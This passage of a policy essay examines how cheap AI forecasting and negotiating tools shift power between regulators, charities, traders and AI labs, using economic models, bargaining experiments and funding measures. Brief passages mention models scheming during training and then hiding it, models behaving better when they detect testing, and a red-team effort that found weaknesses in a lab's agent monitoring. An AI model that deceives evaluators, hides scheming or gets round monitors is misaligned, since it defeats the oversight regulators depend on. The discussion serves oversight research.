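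But reading is only part of a regulator's work. Suppose a case takes ten months, six for analysis and four for letters, legal deadlines and hearings. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the case takes 4.6 months, and the regulator can finish about twice as many cases one after another. If the analysis had taken only two of the ten months, the case would still take 8.2. Tools therefore help bodies that spend most of their time on research, such as charities and newspapers, more than those that have to take companies to court.

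An outside group could also do the analysis for a regulator that has legal powers but too few staff. The EU has opened a channel for any person or organisation to report a suspected breach to the AI Office, and a confidential one for people who work with AI developers. A three-person charity with a good research agent might find that a company's public conduct doesn't match its safety report, then send the evidence to officials who can demand an explanation.

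This arrangement has failed before. From 2000 onwards, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, that Bernard Madoff's investment business was probably a fraud. He inferred this largely from Madoff's reported returns, which were too smooth to be real. In 2009, after the fraud had collapsed on its own, the agency's inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints over sixteen years and carried out several examinations and investigations, but its staff had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades took place.

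The agency had the authority and, thanks to Markopolos, free, high-quality analysis, but it lacked staff with the skill or the will to take the obvious next step. Cheap AI could have told an inexperienced examiner what that step was, which counts in favour of tools. But it will also let anyone write a convincing complaint, so a sound one like his may have to compete for attention with thousands of others.

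The second reply from those who stress tools is that a better-informed public would give regulators the money they need. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* makes this argument about Congress. This autumn is a rough test, because people in Britain and America read about the same incidents. In October the British government promised its institute an extra £120 million. The American office still had $10 million a year in November, although public anxiety was growing and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

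Congress may yet catch up. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the office needed. Even the larger sum is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI, and this could make a bigger budget more likely. Public concern seems to help when a government is already willing to act. But the incidents themselves alarmed people, so neither country's experience shows whether better tools for understanding the news would have the same effect.

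Hadshar's argument also depends on what a would-be autocrat attacks first. One study the post cites found that the freedoms of expression and of civil society groups usually decline first. If so, tools that help people see what is happening would protect the first target. But in *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe leaders who first capture the "referees", such as the courts and law enforcement. In that case, a well-informed public could see these institutions lose their independence and have nobody left to appeal to.

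Hadshar argues that tools anyone can build are worth having as insurance, even if strong institutions would do more good, because they don't depend on governments or AI companies. Most other ways of preventing a concentration of power do, and they could all fail together if both became hostile.

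## When it matters that the other side has a better tool

What an organisation can do with a forecast depends on its staff, its legal powers and what others already know. Suppose a tool forecasts a 60% chance of a serious flood in a riverside town this spring. The council can move the care home's residents uphill, and they will be just as safe if the next town has a better tool. A homeowner can use the same forecast to sell a house before the news gets out, but only if the buyer knows less, and the buyer then bears the loss the owner avoids.

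The council needs absolute accuracy, meaning a good forecast, while the homeowner needs relative accuracy, meaning a better forecast than the buyer's. Uses like the council's are checks, and uses like the homeowner's are contests. Trading, bargaining, lawsuits and lobbying are mostly contests, and a small gap between the two sides' tools matters much more in contests than in checks.

### What it pays to know alone

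Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, worked out the difference for an imaginary community that owns only corn. Each member has 100 units now and will receive 200 next year if it is a good year, or 80 if it is a bad one. Members can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim on one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out only in a good year, and 0.5 if it pays out only in a bad one.

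Suppose one member secretly learns that next year will be good. That member sells all 80 bad-year claims, which will be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and spends it on 133 good-year claims. Next year the member has 333 units instead of 200. The harvest is no larger, so the extra 133 units come from the other members. If everyone had heard the news, nobody would have paid anything for a bad-year claim, and each member would still have ended up with 200 units. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to hear it alone.

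The forecast becomes useful to the community once people can act on it. Hirshleifer next let each member plant one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 extra units next year. Each had to choose in advance between a crop suited to a good year and one suited to a bad year. At the old prices the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 units and the good-year crop 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad year. If everyone hears that the year will be good, they all plant the good-year crop instead and have more corn. But a member who alone knows the year will be good does best to plant the bad-year crop anyway, even though it will be useless, and sell the claims to it to people who don't know.

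The model simplifies by assuming that its members are all alike, that the secret is certain to be true, and that one person's trades are too small to move prices. But it shows why a free public forecast can do more good than a better private one. Public forecasts change what people build and plant, while the holder of a private forecast may profit most when others don't change their plans.

### A contract at 62 cents

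Suppose a prediction-market contract pays $1 if a bill passes and nothing if it fails. It trades at 62 cents, and the true probability is 70%. A buyer who knows this gains 38 cents seven times in ten and loses 62 cents three times in ten, an average gain of 8 cents a share. On 1,000 shares, which cost $620, the buyer can expect to make $80 and the seller can expect to lose $80.

The two traders have almost the same Brier score. On events with a 70% chance, always answering 0.70 averages 0.2100 and always answering 0.62 averages 0.2164. The gap of 0.0064 is the square of the seller's 0.08 error. Because of this squaring, even a very small gap in score can be worth money. Going from ten runs to a thousand could have improved the Brier score of Bridgewater's forecaster by at most about 0.0005. If the better forecaster were exactly right, a gap of that size would be worth about 2 cents on a $1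 contract. A difference of 2 percentage points wouldn't matter to a charity following draft laws, but a trader with a million shares and low fees would gladly pay for the extra runs. The tournaments' evidence that extra spending improves accuracy only slightly is therefore reassuring for checks but much less so for contests.

If the seller gets the same forecast, the price rises to 70 cents because nobody will sell for less. The buyer's average gain falls to zero, though the forecast is just as accurate. If each side paid $8 for the forecast, both are $8 worse off than if neither had bought it. Anyone else can now get a better estimate of the bill's chances for free by looking at the price.

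If a market price already reflected everything a forecast could tell a trader, nobody would pay for the forecast, and the price would have no way to stay accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices must stay a little wrong so that people who pay for information can recover what they spent. As more traders buy the information, each of them gains less, because the price reveals more of it and fewer uninformed traders remain to trade with.

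In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, the share of the information that the price fails to reveal is:

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

Here c is the cost of the information, a is how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of the asset's variation that the information predicts to the variation that nobody can predict. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.1, the price leaves out about 22% of the information. If the cost then falls 13-fold, Roodman and Bye's estimate for one year, the price leaves out less than 2%.

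Cheap forecasts should therefore reduce the profits from ordinary forecasting skill and make market prices more informative for people who don't buy forecasts. However, the formula assumes that everyone who pays gets the same information, so it doesn't show that people are protected from a trader with a better tool than anyone else can buy. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected markets to become thin when information is very cheap, because people who agree have less reason to trade.

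### What the forecasting companies claim to earn

The most striking profit figures come from two company founders who spoke to Scott Alexander. One is the $35 that reportedly became $2 million on Kalshi. The other, reported on Astral Codex Ten, comes from the founder of FutureSearch, who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning that its bets on rising and falling shares roughly cancel out if the whole market moves. The company said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, another prediction market, by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders but allows that the stock-market result could be luck.

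Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost sixteen doublings, or about one every two weeks for seven months. Skill could explain some of this. With an 8-cent edge like the one above, a trader needs about 130 independent bets before the expected profit is twice a typical swing from luck, and Alexander says the AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But people who made a fortune are more likely to describe their results at a prediction-market conference than people who lost their stake. Both founders also gain if customers and investors believe them.

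Even if the profits are real, the AI systems may not forecast much better than people. Alexander thinks the best bots are very slightly ahead of the best humans in finance and very slightly behind in everything else. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide what to bet, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can repeat the process all day. A watchdog with the same forecasting skill but no money to bet would gain nothing from this.

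Foreknowledge can also be sold, though Hirshleifer pointed out that anyone can claim to have it. Public leaderboards now help forecasting companies prove that they do. But a company that both trades and sells forecasts can keep its best ones for itself, and its customers cannot tell. This matters little to a charity asking about draft laws, because most draft laws have no market to trade in. Traders do have one reason to share what they know. A trader who buys at 62 cents can publish the evidence, push the price to 70 cents and sell at once. Readers then get the forecast for free, but only after the trader has bought, and from someone who profits if they believe it.

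### Agents that bargain for their owners

Informed traders help set the market price of a share, which gives some protection to a person who buys at that price. A person haggling over a used car has no such protection, so a better agent on the other side could cost them more.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When a weaker model (GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models) replaced DeepSeek-R1 on one side of a deal between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, buyers with the weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more and sellers with the weaker agent received 7 to 14% less.

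These percentages are shares of the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. A shop that buys a phone for $800 and sells it for $860 instead of $1,000 loses 14% of the price but 70% of its profit. Weak agents also made plain mistakes. The smallest Qwen model in the main test agreed to deals above its owner's budget nearly 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Agents with bigger budgets haggled less and got smaller discounts, so wealth did not always help. The models are now old, and the experiment involved no human owners who might have noticed a bad deal.

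In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without asking them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

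The owners did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real preference for Opus, and a loss of $2.50 may not have bothered anyone. Anthropic also warns that Opus may have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate its skill at haggling. But if people can't tell that they are getting worse deals, they have no reason to change agents or complain, and the gap could last longer than in a market where losses show up in an account balance.

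A stronger AI agent can take a larger share of a deal without increasing the total gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply-chain deals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Every negotiation ended in a deal. Before counting the cost of delay, mixed pairs achieved 96.8% of the possible joint gain and equal pairs achieved 96.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger model took a bigger share whether it was buying or selling, largely by holding out for longer. Between models from different companies, however, the more capable one did not reliably win.

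The person instructing an AI agent may matter more than the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents haggling over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find the car for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bigger bonus for a bigger share. Differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation in results, according to Bronevetsky's notes (2026) on Imas's talk about the study. Better models made little difference. The team calls the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and thinks it could become a new source of inequality.

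Anthropic found almost the opposite. Its participants gained nothing significant by telling their agents to bargain hard, while the choice of model mattered a lot. The difference may come from how people instructed their agents. Anthropic's employees answered questions for less than ten minutes, whereas the people in the car study wrote a strategy and practised it. If so, a specialist charity could make up for a weaker model by instructing it well, but a shopper who presses a button would get whatever the model can do unaided.

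Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, cite most of these experiments as early evidence that the owner of a weaker agent will lose. They leave open whether this inequality would be worse than today's, in which mainly wealthy people have lawyers and brokers to bargain for them. Someone who has always accepted a company's first offer might do better with a weak agent than with none, even if the company's agent is stronger.

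### Lawsuits and lobbying

Giving both sides the same tool removes the advantage in the 62-cent trade, but it may not in court. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished repeat players, who go to court often, from one-shotters, who may go only once. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*, explains that repeat players have the resources to "play for rules", that is, to care about the precedent a case sets as well as its outcome.

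Suppose a landlord has 400 similar disputes over deposits, and a forecasting tool gives the landlord an 85% chance of winning one of them and a 30% chance of winning another. The landlord settles with the tenant who would probably win and takes the other case to judgment. Over the years, court rulings will tend to favour landlords. A tenant with the same tool can learn the odds and ask for a better settlement, but has little reason to turn down the money to win a rule that would help the other 399. Repeat players like the landlord can also reuse a legal strategy and build informal relations with judges and clerks, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) points out.

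Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a comment on the research that followed Galanter's article, concluded that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing mattered in litigation, or even that richer parties did better.

Good forecasts can also help both sides in a lawsuit. Suppose a sacked worker claims $100,000, has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. On average, a trial would leave the worker with $45,000 and cost the employer $75,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. A worker who wrongly believes the chance is 95% will hold out for at least $80,000, and the two sides will waste $30,000 on a trial. An accurate forecast for the worker would save that money, though the better bargainer would still get more of it.

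Lobbying is a contest when both sides want something scarce, such as the last amendment a committee has time for. If a charity learns on Monday which committee member is undecided, but a company used its tool to find out the previous Friday, the member may already have promised the company a vote.

### A regulator facing a lab

Some of a regulator's work overseeing an AI lab is checking and some is competing with the lab, so the lab's better tools hurt the regulator more in some tasks than in others.

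| Regulator's task | Check or contest | Does the lab's better tool make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test the lab has reported | Check | No, if the regulator has the model and the test |
| Looking for a dangerous ability that the lab says is absent | Check | Only if the lab or the model hides the ability |
| Forecasting whether a serious accident is likely | Check | No, and it could help if the lab acts on its own forecast |
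| Judging a long written argument that a model is safe | Both | Yes, if the lab uses the tool to find what will persuade the reader |
| Choosing which parts of the lab's work to inspect | Contest | Yes, if the lab can predict the choice |
| Negotiating a deadline or defending a fine in court | Contest | Yes |

The checks would favour the regulator if checking a claim were always easier than producing it. That is true of some claims. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. A claim that a model can do something is similar, because the lab can demonstrate it.

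A claim that a model will almost never do something is much harder to check. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests without a failure. At 10 cents each, the cost rises from $300 to $300,000. A regulator that starts from scratch has to pay as much as the lab did.

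Sampling the lab's records can take far less work. Suppose the lab has run the three million tests and reported no failures, and the regulator reads 300 of the records, chosen at random. If one record in a hundred contains a failure that the lab missed or hid, the regulator has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per record, the reading takes about 25 hours. Because the choice is random, no forecasting tool can help the lab predict which records the regulator will read.

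But for sampling to work, the regulator needs every record, including those of abandoned tests, and labs often withhold that evidence. A lab that tries a test 20 times, with a 5% chance of passing by luck each time, has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Even a complete, accurate record can mislead if the tests don't resemble real use, or if the model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. In both cases, the sample would miss failures that happen outside the tests.

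METR's work this year shows how much the effort of checking can vary. Its assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, which is tiny compared with the cost of the research it assessed, but it depended on Anthropic's own data. At OpenAI, METR's AI agents wrote more analysis than its investigators could check. A regulator with a weaker tool than the lab's is most exposed when judging a written safety argument, because the lab can keep rewriting the argument until its own tool finds no objections, without making the model any safer.

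A lab's better tools put a regulator at less of a disadvantage if the law puts the burden of proof on the lab. The regulator can then reject an argument it can't follow and ask for evidence that is easy to check. If it imposes a fine and the lab appeals, the burden may shift back to the regulator, which then has to prove its case in court. But regulators usually go to court repeatedly, so one that can choose which breaches to pursue can start with the case it is most likely to win and use the ruling in later ones.

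## Measures that change who gets the tools

A regulator with weaker tools than the lab it oversees can get help. Governments, foundations and the labs already give some overseers and researchers money, computers, early access to models or working code, and a few lawmakers have started to require labs to show their evidence. Each measure mainly narrows one or two of the gaps in money, permission, information and skill, so an organisation behind on all four will need several.

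### Credits and grants

The simplest measure is to pay for an organisation's use of AI, either in cash or in credits that let it use a company's models free up to a set value. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. By February the fund had over £27 million for about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The institute gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

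These grants are for research, so a charity that tracks draft laws would probably not qualify. A fund for watchdogs could be much smaller. Giving 100 organisations $20,000 each would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of the American testing office's budget.

Funding from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the British fund, about a fifth, and the institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models. A lab that gives an overseer credits can stop giving them, and the overseer may hesitate to publish a harsh report when its credits are about to run out. Donors also decide how many credits are available. Metaculus (2026) expected to ask bot makers to use fewer of its free OpenAI credits, which had run out faster than those from other companies.

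Some overseers refuse cash from AI companies but accept credits. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from the staff of the leading ones, but uses "significant free tokens". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's rule is looser than METR's because it allows donations from AI company employees, who contributed to the $7.5 million it had raised by its launch, according to The Decoder.

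METR could easily have paid for the credits that OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face investigation, which were worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August. It still depended on OpenAI, because only OpenAI could raise the usage limit and switch off the safety filters. Using another lab's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An overseer can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if a weaker model is good enough for the work.

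### Public computers

Public computing programmes give researchers free time on large machines. In the US, the National AI Research Resource started as a pilot in January 2024 and links researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It would have expired this January, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making it permanent. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, and the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional centres.

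Britain has published more detail about its machines and who may use them. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the government's technology department, DSIT, commits over £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as powerful as an Nvidia H100. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 200 times as much computing power. Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips this April, nine months after the launch, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now also lists a new machine at Cambridge.

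A British watchdog with some technical staff might get time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a route for researchers from universities, industry and "other UK organisations". It offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five chips running continuously, which should be plenty to run an open-weight model on 200 draft laws a week. The biggest awards, up to 1.4 million hours, go to scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion and medical research.

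Start-ups are also competing for computing time. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's Sovereign AI fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would take 17 months to supply that with all its chips running non-stop. The government doubled the start-ups' share.

In Britain, DSIT promises the AI Security Institute its own computing capacity for oversight and lets the institute decide how to use it. DSIT gives no figure, and the promise does not cover ordinary regulators or charities. The US programme's goals include advancing AI "interpretability, security and trust", but the announcement of the new centre reserves no share of the computing for that work. The EU pools supercomputers through the EuroHPC partnership, whose "AI factories" combine computers with support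 for researchers and young companies. British researchers and businesses can use them too.

Most watchdogs lack staff and good models more than they lack chips, but one skilled team can use a public supercomputer on behalf of many others. A university could repeat Mantic's experiment there, fine-tune an open-weight model on forecasting questions and publish the result, so that charities would not have to train anything themselves. The strongest models would still be unavailable, because the machine can run only models that its users can copy.

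### Early and special access

Money does not help an overseer if the developer refuses to give it access. Some developers do let outsiders test models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this year when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. This kind of access narrows the gaps in permission and information only for people who test models, and does not give a pollution regulator any forecasting tools.

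Testers also have to expose their questions. An evaluator that tests a model through the company's ordinary service sends its questions to the company, which could train the next model on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but companies almost never hand over a frontier model's weights. In August, AVERI and Google published a trial of a way round this, using a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research describes how it worked:

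1. Both sides agreed in advance on the code that would run.
2. Google put in its encrypted model and AVERI put in its encrypted questions. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read.
3. The hardware produced a signed record of which code was running, so that neither side could secretly swap in something else.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

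The code contained trade secrets, so the designers let each side black out parts of it. Blacked-out code may use only a short list of approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not rewrite all of its code to fit this rule in time for the trial, and AVERI accepted the exception. Google's own services also signed and checked the hardware's record, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The extra computing was under 5%. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, and a small overseer has little staff time to spare.

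AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model scored. Everyone who gets access also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The enclave addresses this risk well because the evaluator never holds the model.

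Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants outsiders to examine a model during its training. It argues that a model may scheme halfway through training and then learn to hide it before the final version, which outsiders normally test. Under its proposal, outsiders would first get access to unfinished versions of the model, then to training data, and finally to records of how the developer reacted to warning signs. The work could run alongside training and would not delay a release. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to do such assessments itself. It also admits that developers may see little benefit, because they have the least reason to look for the failures that most need an outsider.

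### Shared code and prizes

Metaculus gives away the code for a simple forecasting bot, with a 30-minute video on setting it up. Its contests offer prizes and donated credits. The rules of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* require winners to be willing to share their code or a description of how their bot works, and to fill in a survey about their methods. A smaller contest with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes runs every two weeks, so beginners quickly find out whether a change to their bot has helped. These measures narrow the gaps in money and skill, and they cost $175,000 a year in prizes, plus the credits and Metaculus's staff.

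Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring were hobbyists, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). But people who use a template still need good judgment. Metaculus (2026) published advice from 37 bot makers. One had come 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then added several clever features without testing them and dropped to about 63rd. Another added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, after which the bot answered 50% to everything without any warning. A charity could easily make the same mistake and not notice for weeks.

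The sharing rule may also fail to make the best methods public, because a description is enough to satisfy it and a company that trades on its forecasts can choose not to take part. Forethought would still want open tools, because outsiders can examine how they reach their answers. When two sides disagree about whether to trust an open tool, they can look at the record instead of taking the maker's word. Forethought thinks this matters most for tools that track misinformation, since a biased one that millions of people already trust would be very hard to displace.

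### Testing tools instead of building them

Forethought suggests that organisations with good motives and little money should test epistemic tools and publish the results, which could be cheaper than building tools and would push richer developers to do better. This mainly narrows the gap in skill, because a town council that can't judge a forecasting tool itself can read a table of scores.

The saving depends on what the organisation would otherwise have built. The FutureSearch team needed 1,417 questions to detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. Testing one commercial tool on that many questions would cost about $2,800 to $7,100 at FutureSearch's high-effort price of $2 to $5 a question. A simple bot takes a programmer about two weeks, or $9,600 at $120 an hour, so testing one tool is only a little cheaper than building a basic one. But testing is far cheaper than building a rival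 to the best tools, and every buyer can use the same results. The questions would have to be about the future, because a commercial tool could look up the answers to old ones.

Companies can game a test by entering many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. MINT Research notes that Meta tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models. If luck typically moves a score by one point either way, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about two points too high on average. Testers can limit entries, as Metaculus does by allowing each user one bot that can win prizes, or publish the score of every version.

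Organizations that test AI systems also need money, and the companies they test are the obvious donors. ARC Prize, a foundation whose puzzles measure how well AI systems reason, accepts donations from AI labs only if they agree to its standard testing policy. This protects the scores from donors' influence as long as the foundation could keep operating after losing any one of them, so it is safer to have several donors.

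### Audits, a token tax and a new office

Laws can force a company to show its evidence. In July, Illinois passed a law requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from January 2028 and publish summaries. The audits will check whether a company meets its obligations. The EU's code of practice for AI developers already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

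This measure does the most to reduce the information gap, and the companies pay most of the cost. But each company hires its own auditor, who may be lenient to keep the contract. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leading policy research at OpenAI, sees financial auditing as a cautionary example and has suggested a shared industry fund, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. The Illinois law also does not cover start-ups that are racing but have revenue below its threshold. Lowering the threshold would make small, cautious companies pay for audits too.

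Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called for a token tax at the September panel on "tokenocracy", Broadband Breakfast reported. The report doesn't include a rate, but a government could tax sales of AI use and spend the money on oversight. A 1% tax on $1 billion of sales would raise $10 million, as much as the American testing office gets in a year. A charity that spent $20,000 on AI would pay at most $200 in tax.

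A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would fall hardest on the cheap models that small organisations use. It would add 15% to the 68 cents per million that US companies on Ramp were paying on average, but only 1% to the price of a model that costs $10. If that average dropped 13-fold, the tax would be nearly twice the price of the tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this. Either tax would miss a lab's use of its own models unless the law counted it, and watchdogs find that use the hardest to match.

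Another panellist, Johannes Bauer of Michigan State University, wants a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment to study AI for Congress. The old one cost a little over $20 million a year. A new office would narrow the skill gap for legislators, but Congress could close the office again, and its analysts would have only the information available to outsiders. It would be much more useful if the law also gave it the right to read the full audits.

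### Which tools help small, cautious users

Funders have to choose which tools to support, and five features make a tool more likely to help a small organisation:

- A useful version is cheap.
- Spending more soon stops helping.
- It works on public data.
- Other people can check its answers.
- It becomes more useful as more people use it.

The table applies them to a forecasting bot, a project that monitors data centres by satellite, and a private strategy assistant, meaning an AI adviser that reads an organisation's own files and plans its negotiations or lobbying.

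| Feature | Forecasting bot | Satellite monitoring | Private strategy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap at useful quality | Yes, a dollar or two a question | Free to read, costly to produce | Yes, for basic advice |
| Spending more soon stops helping | Yes for checks, less so for trading | Partly, since money buys sharper images and more sites | No, if the other side keeps spending |
| Works on public data | Usually | Yes | No |
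| Others can check it | Yes, after the events | Yes, by counting the same fans | No, because the plan is secret |
| Better with more users | Yes for public forecasts, no for trading | Yes | No |

The forecasting bot is most useful when its owner publishes the forecasts. A charity that posts its forecasts for 200 draft laws lets other groups reuse them and builds a record that anyone can score. Publishing can do harm if people trust the forecasts too much. If everyone believed the 1% chance that FutureSearch's tool gave the treaty between the US and China, donors might abandon the campaign for it, which would help make the forecast come true. Forethought thinks forecasters are still a long way from having that much influence.

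The satellite project needs a few experts and a steady supply of images, so most small organisations could never run a project like it, but one group can do the work and publish it. Readers also improve the result by reporting mistakes, such as a misidentified cooling unit. The project is therefore a good use of a grant, even though it looks expensive compared with a bot.

The strategy assistant fails nearly every test, yet it may be the tool a weak organisation wants most. A tenants' association facing a landlord's lawyers would be better off with a mediocre adviser than with none. Sharp and colleagues ask whether governments should provide a public AI agent or subsidise private ones, on the view that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They warn that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Subsidising a choice of private assistants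 reduces that risk, but the landlord could still buy a better one.

All five features favour small organisations, which are not necessarily cautious. Metaculus's free bot is as useful to a ten-person start-up racing to sell hacking tools as to a three-person charity. A US lab that reads, for free, that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 might conclude that it has time to slow down, or that one more push would put it too far ahead to catch. Cheap tools can also hurt a rich lab that is delaying a model for safety reasons, because they help its less careful rivals catch up.

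Funders who care about caution therefore have to consider what information a tool provides as well as who can afford it. For example, a public record of which companies' safety claims held up would be very useful to a regulator, an insurer or a nervous customer, but much less useful to a company racing to build the next model.
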